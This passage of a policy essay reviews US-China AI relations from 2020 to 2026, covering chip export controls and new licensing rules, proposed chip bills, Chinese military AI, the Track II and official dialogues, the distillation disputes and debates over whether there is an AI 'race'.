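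The commentary mainly argues that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei more customers in China and abroad, and so more reason to invest. It adds that Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips come close to matching American ones, companies in those regions may choose Huawei for their data centers too. The commentary recommends selling China highly capable chips but holding back the very best.

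The commentary's argument about devices is weak. It cites Huawei's widespread advertising as a sign of the company's reach but does not explain why a phone's brand should determine which chips a data center uses. People can already use a Huawei phone to reach services that run on Nvidia hardware.

The argument about customers is stronger, and it resembles the reason Khan and Flynn gave for continuing to sell chips. Supporters of controls reply that Beijing would build up Huawei anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, argued that Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia long before the United States restricted the company's chips. In its account, China learns from foreign suppliers, builds up domestic competitors and then pushes the suppliers out.

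The case of a better Nvidia chip, the H200, gives this reply some support, because American permission alone evidently could not keep Chinese companies buying American chips. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to license the H200 for China, Beijing approved some imports but attached conditions meant to protect its push for self-reliance. Faisal reports that a year later Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

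Huawei also needs factories that can fill its orders. If equipment controls limit how many advanced chips SMIC can make, extra demand will raise Huawei's prices and profits more than its output, at least for some years. The case for selling chips is therefore strongest when equipment controls are weak, because a chip ban then helps a competitor that can expand.

### Do strict controls need superintelligence?

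Mark MacCarthy made a different case for looser controls in the February 2026 commentary that quoted Miller. He started from a question that Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had posed in Foreign Affairs a month earlier, whether AI progress will speed up toward superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks) or level off. If superintelligence is close, delaying China by a few years could let American companies reach it first and give the United States a lasting economic and military advantage. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman wanted the tightest enforceable controls.

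MacCarthy accepted that reasoning but thought superintelligence no longer looked close. He wrote that scaling, or improving models with more data and computing power, seemed to have "hit a wall", and that leading models were becoming interchangeable. In that case, controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market for little gain, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had built strong models despite the restrictions. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise says the controls' value depends on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or a decade or more.

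AI capabilities kept rising quickly through 2026, contrary to MacCarthy's claim that they had plateaued. This does not prove that superintelligence is near, but his claim can no longer justify looser export controls.

Supporters of controls also have an answer that does not depend on superintelligence. The speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing noted that advanced AI chips have significant military and civilian uses, which is why earlier administrations judged their sale on national security grounds. Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI would bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages, and that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Better intelligence analysis or cyber operations could help an army long before AI surpassed people at everything.

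The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. MacCarthy defended sales of the H200, which is much slower than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the August 2025 commentary also supports withholding the best hardware. They differ mainly on how far behind the most advanced chips an exported chip should be.

### The rules at the end of 2026

American policy has alternately loosened and tightened since early 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On January 15, 2026, it also replaced the presumption of denial for licenses to export chips such as the H200 to China with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

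The license conditions are demanding. The combined computing power of the exported chips may not exceed half that of chips shipped to customers in the United States, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. The rule in the Federal Register requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment before export. Buyers must screen remote users, and applicants must list those from China and several other countries. The government also collects 25 percent of the sale price, which some commentators consider an illegal license fee.

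Controls on shipments to China do not stop a Chinese company from using chips outside China. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to its offices abroad. The Commerce Department restated this rule in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a foreign data center. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore among the alleged routes.

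A rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires exporters to get a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of computing power. An H200 chip is rated at a little under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators must add up the computing power of linked data centers, and those already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

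The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim of the new rule was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). An earlier Brookings commentary, *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation*, had warned that overly broad limits on cloud computing could hurt research at American universities. The rule mostly avoids that danger because it depends on where the customer is headquartered, though data center operators now have to determine that.

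Congress may go further. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The same day, Scott backed a set of chip bills for the annual defense package (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

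Faisal describes the three bills as follows:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls.

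The MATCH Act comes closest to what Khan and Flynn proposed in 2020. They expected China's existing chipmaking machines to wear out because foreign companies would no longer repair them. Negotiators have softened the bill's limits on repairs, so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

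## Race or dialogue: rival accounts of Chinese AI, 2020–2026

One argument for restricting chips was that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would use them. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), a paper for the Global China series, Elsa Kania tried to establish how far the PLA had come with AI. She worked from public sources, many in Chinese, including a 2019 defense white paper, military newspapers, technical papers and products displayed at arms fairs. The PLA's official dictionary had an entry for "AI weapon" by 2011, defining it as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, identify and destroy enemy targets automatically.

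Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded such a weapon, but some of its equipment came close. Engineers had worked for years on missiles that recognize their targets. The army had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and the navy had used an underwater glider in exercises in the South China Sea. Chinese companies accounted for over 90 percent of armed drone sales, so any autonomy they added could spread to other armies.

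Kania acknowledged the limits of this evidence. A drone that picks its own targets can look identical to one that a pilot steers from the ground. Chinese media may mislead on purpose, and secret programs very likely went beyond anything in public sources. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a later paper from CSET, the Georgetown center where Khan and Flynn worked, draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the obstacles Chinese experts see to military AI.

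She was skeptical of China's diplomacy on the subject. At United Nations talks in April 2018, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once started, struck indiscriminately, and taught themselves functions that people had not expected. No military seemed to want a weapon like that, so China would have given up almost nothing under the ban. The Pentagon's definition is much broader, covering any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

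Kania worried most about accidents. The PLA had little recent combat experience and no published policy on testing, and it might rush unreliable systems into service to catch up with the United States. But she saw no clear evidence that it was more eager than other militaries to remove people from decisions. She recommended that the Pentagon be careful about announcing new programs, since earlier announcements may have spurred Chinese programs. She also wanted talks on AI safety and testing, first between unofficial experts and eventually between governments.

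### The Track II talks with Tsinghua University

Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing had begun unofficial talks of this kind in about 2019. Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar, and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, described them in April 2024 in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries without publicity. The ninth was in Munich on February 18, 2024.

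According to Hass and Kahl, the two teams agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that such weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control" and that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The teams then worked on a glossary, starting with six terms that included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their governments had already published instead of trying to negotiate shared ones, a sensible way to deal with the mismatch Kania had found. China Daily reported that the glossary came out in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told the newspaper that the point was to understand "why we define things differently".

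Most of what is known about these talks comes from people who took part in them, and the experts could not commit their governments to anything. A phrase like "appropriate human oversight" also leaves open how much oversight is enough. The talks did survive a pandemic and a change of American president, and by January 2025 participants from both countries were willing to discuss them in public, at a webinar titled *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?*

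### The 2024 roadmap and the first official talks

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Two months later, Hass and Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agenda in *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They noted that the White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI, while China's state news agency said only that there would be a dialogue. Since "AI" could mean anything from face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons, Hass and Webster thought officials had to choose a few specific problems.

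They proposed three topics for talks between the two countries. The first was military AI. They thought getting both countries to give it up was unachievable, but common expectations about testing were possible. An early success could be an agreement that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. The second topic was standards for sharing sensitive data safely, for example in research on disease or climate. The third was making the two countries' labels for AI-generated content compatible. They wanted to keep American export controls and Chinese domestic surveillance off the agenda because neither government would give way on them.

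US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI. The meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Six months later, Biden and Xi pledged "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which Webster and Hass had suggested as an early success.

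R. David Edelman, a nonresident Brookings fellow at MIT who took part in the Track II talks, gives them some of the credit for the pledge. In *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a mid-2025 collection of short forecasts by Brookings scholars, he writes that defense officials in each capital had suspected the other side of bringing AI close to nuclear launch decisions, and that years of unofficial discussion helped dispel this fear.

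The pledge's wording is close to what the Track II teams had agreed, so some influence is plausible. But it required little of either country. Kania had already thought it "all but certain" that Xi would keep nuclear decisions for himself. The pledge is also narrower than some descriptions of it, such as Patricia Kim's statement in the same collection that the two countries had promised to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. Under the pledge, a president could make the final decision personally and still rely on an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles.

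### Chan's account of what China wants

China's goals for AI partly determine what the two countries can usefully agree on. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Thornton China Center, discussed those goals in a March 2026 commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*, and in written testimony to a House committee on April 16. He argued that American companies are racing toward AGI, while Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. A few Chinese executives, including DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive, do talk about AGI, but Chan thinks most of the industry is competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

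Efficiency matters to Chinese companies because they have fewer chips and less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese labs therefore rely heavily on designs that run only part of a model for each piece of text. They also use quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In his commentary, Chan describes halving memory use with no loss of performance, but in his testimony he mentions research in which extreme quantization made models worse.

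Chan's main evidence on adoption is the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. For physical machines, he cites Unitree, a Chinese company that made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China's suppliers of batteries, sensors and other parts that robots share with electric cars. He grants that Waymo and Tesla lead the world in self-driving technology.

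The download figures are less informative than they seem because they leave out the leading American models, which earn the most money. Nobody can download those models, since their owners sell access and keep the parameters. The figures also don't show how widely Chinese companies use AI at home. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in spreading AI through its economy, because surveys of adoption in the two countries contradict each other.

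It is also hard to tell whether Chinese labs focus on efficiency because they have a different goal or because they lack chips. A lab that wanted AGI but had too little computing power would work on efficiency too. Chan accepts that Chinese companies are acting partly out of necessity. His best evidence that Beijing has other priorities is its limits on imports of Nvidia's H200, since a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken the chips. But those limits don't show what DeepSeek or Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, would do with a larger supply.

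Events later in 2026 mostly fit Chan's description. When Amazon released Ergo in December as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still outscored it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). But Chinese labs still need chips, despite their efficiency. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centers.

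Chan told Congress to keep export controls but use them selectively, to deny technology to the Chinese military and preserve the American lead in the most advanced models. He thought the controls slowed Chinese labs in the short run but sped up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. Nvidia held 90 percent or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 percent.

He wanted most of the effort to go into fixing American weaknesses, starting with electricity. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centers wait for permits and grid connections. He also suggested financial incentives for American open-weight models and more computing power for university researchers.

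### How much do Chinese labs owe to distillation?

The committee that heard Chan titled its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", which suggested a different view of Chinese progress. The concern was distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic had reported large distillation campaigns by several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them.

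Chan called these campaigns serious and said the United States should prevent them, but he did not think they fully explained how good Chinese models had become. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs publish technical papers whose innovations American researchers recognize. He added that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. This point is weak because many Chinese researchers work in the United States. The chart he used comes from a Carnegie Endowment article about how many have stayed there.

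American officials have since taken a harder line. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

The technical papers show that Chinese labs invent things, so copying cannot be the whole explanation, but they leave open how good the same models would be without the outputs of American models. The best test would be for American companies to block distillation effectively and see whether Chinese models fall further behind. Exactly how much distillation contributes may not matter much for policy, since even a partial contribution is worth preventing if doing so barely affects ordinary customers.

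### Whether "race" is the right word

In the June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, Hass put that question to Chan and Edelman, and both said no. Chan thought the word oversimplified the relationship, and he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but doesn't expect one decisive breakthrough. Edelman said Americans use the idea largely to justify policies after the fact. He thought it had deeper political and economic roots in China, where the government and companies are pursuing practical uses of AI.

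Edelman and Chan object to the idea of a single finish line, but both still expected competition. Edelman favored the United States to lead in new discoveries because it attracts talent and investment from around the world. Chan agreed about software but expected China to innovate faster in robots and autonomous vehicles. Edelman also warned that American companies were already choosing Chinese models, in some cases for about 5 percent of the price.

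Hass had made a related argument in the 2025 collection, rejecting the idea of a race because it assumed that the United States could control how fast China advanced. He expected the two countries to develop AI "side-by-side", with neither gaining a decisive edge, and cited a fall in the performance gap between their best models from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States still led in 2026, by several months or more in Chan's estimate. A lead of that length can correspond to a small difference in scores, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

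The other forecasts in the collection show how much Brookings scholars disagreed:

- Patricia Kim called the rivalry a "high-stakes race". She thought the greater danger was terrorists and rogue states, which have less reason for restraint and can get AI far more easily than enriched uranium.
- Nicol Turner Lee thought cooperation was "far out of reach". She feared that cuts to research funding and visas for foreign students would cost the United States its lead.
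- Melanie Sisson wanted Washington to make America strong rather than try to make China weak. She thought a less confrontational policy might also create room for talks on military AI.
- Elham Tabassi, the AIET Initiative's director, favored restricting military uses while allowing open collaboration on other research. She hoped that shared technical benchmarks would build trust.

Hass and Chan also differ on whether Washington can slow China. Hass wrote that the Biden administration's controls had not slowed Chinese progress and had, if anything, sped it up. Chan thinks the controls are working in the near term, because Chinese labs cannot train models on the American scale. Chan has the better evidence, since Chinese companies are still looking for Nvidia chips abroad, which would make little sense if the shortage did not hurt them.

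### Could the United States slow itself down?

Tabassi and Chan discussed this with their colleague Thomas Wright in a September 2026 podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, as warnings of catastrophic risk were growing. Chan's account of Chinese strategy makes a slowdown look less dangerous than talk of a race suggests. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, a delay in building the most powerful American models would not give it a decisive advantage.

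Cybersecurity is the hardest case for that argument. In the June podcast, Chan said the United States should keep its lead there, because it would be bad for China to be first with a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and test it on American defenses. Edelman also insisted that the country stay at the frontier, and said estimates of its lead ranged from three to 18 months. A six-month pause could therefore use up the whole lead or only a third of it. Distillation would reduce the effect somewhat, because Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to learn if those models stopped improving.

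A joint slowdown would avoid the problem, if China agreed to one. The analyst Alvin Wang Graylin dismissed the belief that China would press ahead while the United States slowed as "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Hass's side-by-side picture allows for reciprocal limits on harmful uses of AI, a more modest goal. Either agreement would need a way to check compliance, and Kim's point that AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear material applies to governments as well as terrorists.

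### The official dialogue and the incident channel

*Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview between Hass and Chan, appeared in May 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing. Chan proposed nonbinding safety guidelines for advanced models, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. Common guidelines would stop criminals from choosing the less restrictive country's models. He did not expect either government to accept binding limits on military AI.

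In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (July 2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed a more limited approach, in which the two countries would exchange technical best practices without negotiating. Citing the stalled 2024 Geneva meeting, they advised both governments to send technical experts along with senior officials. They also wanted the exchange to exclude export controls, access to American models and open-source policy.

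Leaving out open-source policy would make talks easier but leave a large gap. Tabassi noted that users can remove an open-weight model's safety restrictions. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so guidelines that apply only when a company releases a model would do little about what people do with it afterward.

The two governments announced their agreement after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, planned its next exchange for November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement simply says "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments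 would also speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so the dialogue was never likely to produce a slowdown.

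After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said on November 20 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement goes well beyond the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons and will be much harder to apply. Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings defense scholar, had predicted that human battle managers would probably be unable to stop hundreds or thousands of missiles and drones at once. An officer who switches on an automated defense is "involved" in one sense, even if the system then picks every target.

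The incident channel raises practical questions too. Public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17. Brookings held an online discussion of the dialogue and the channel on November 23, under the title *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*

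On the June podcast, Edelman imagined an air-defense system that used some AI shooting down a plane. Neither government could explain what had happened, and commanders had little time to decide how to respond. Such a case could belong to the AI channel, the military crisis lines or both, and officials would need to know in advance which to use.
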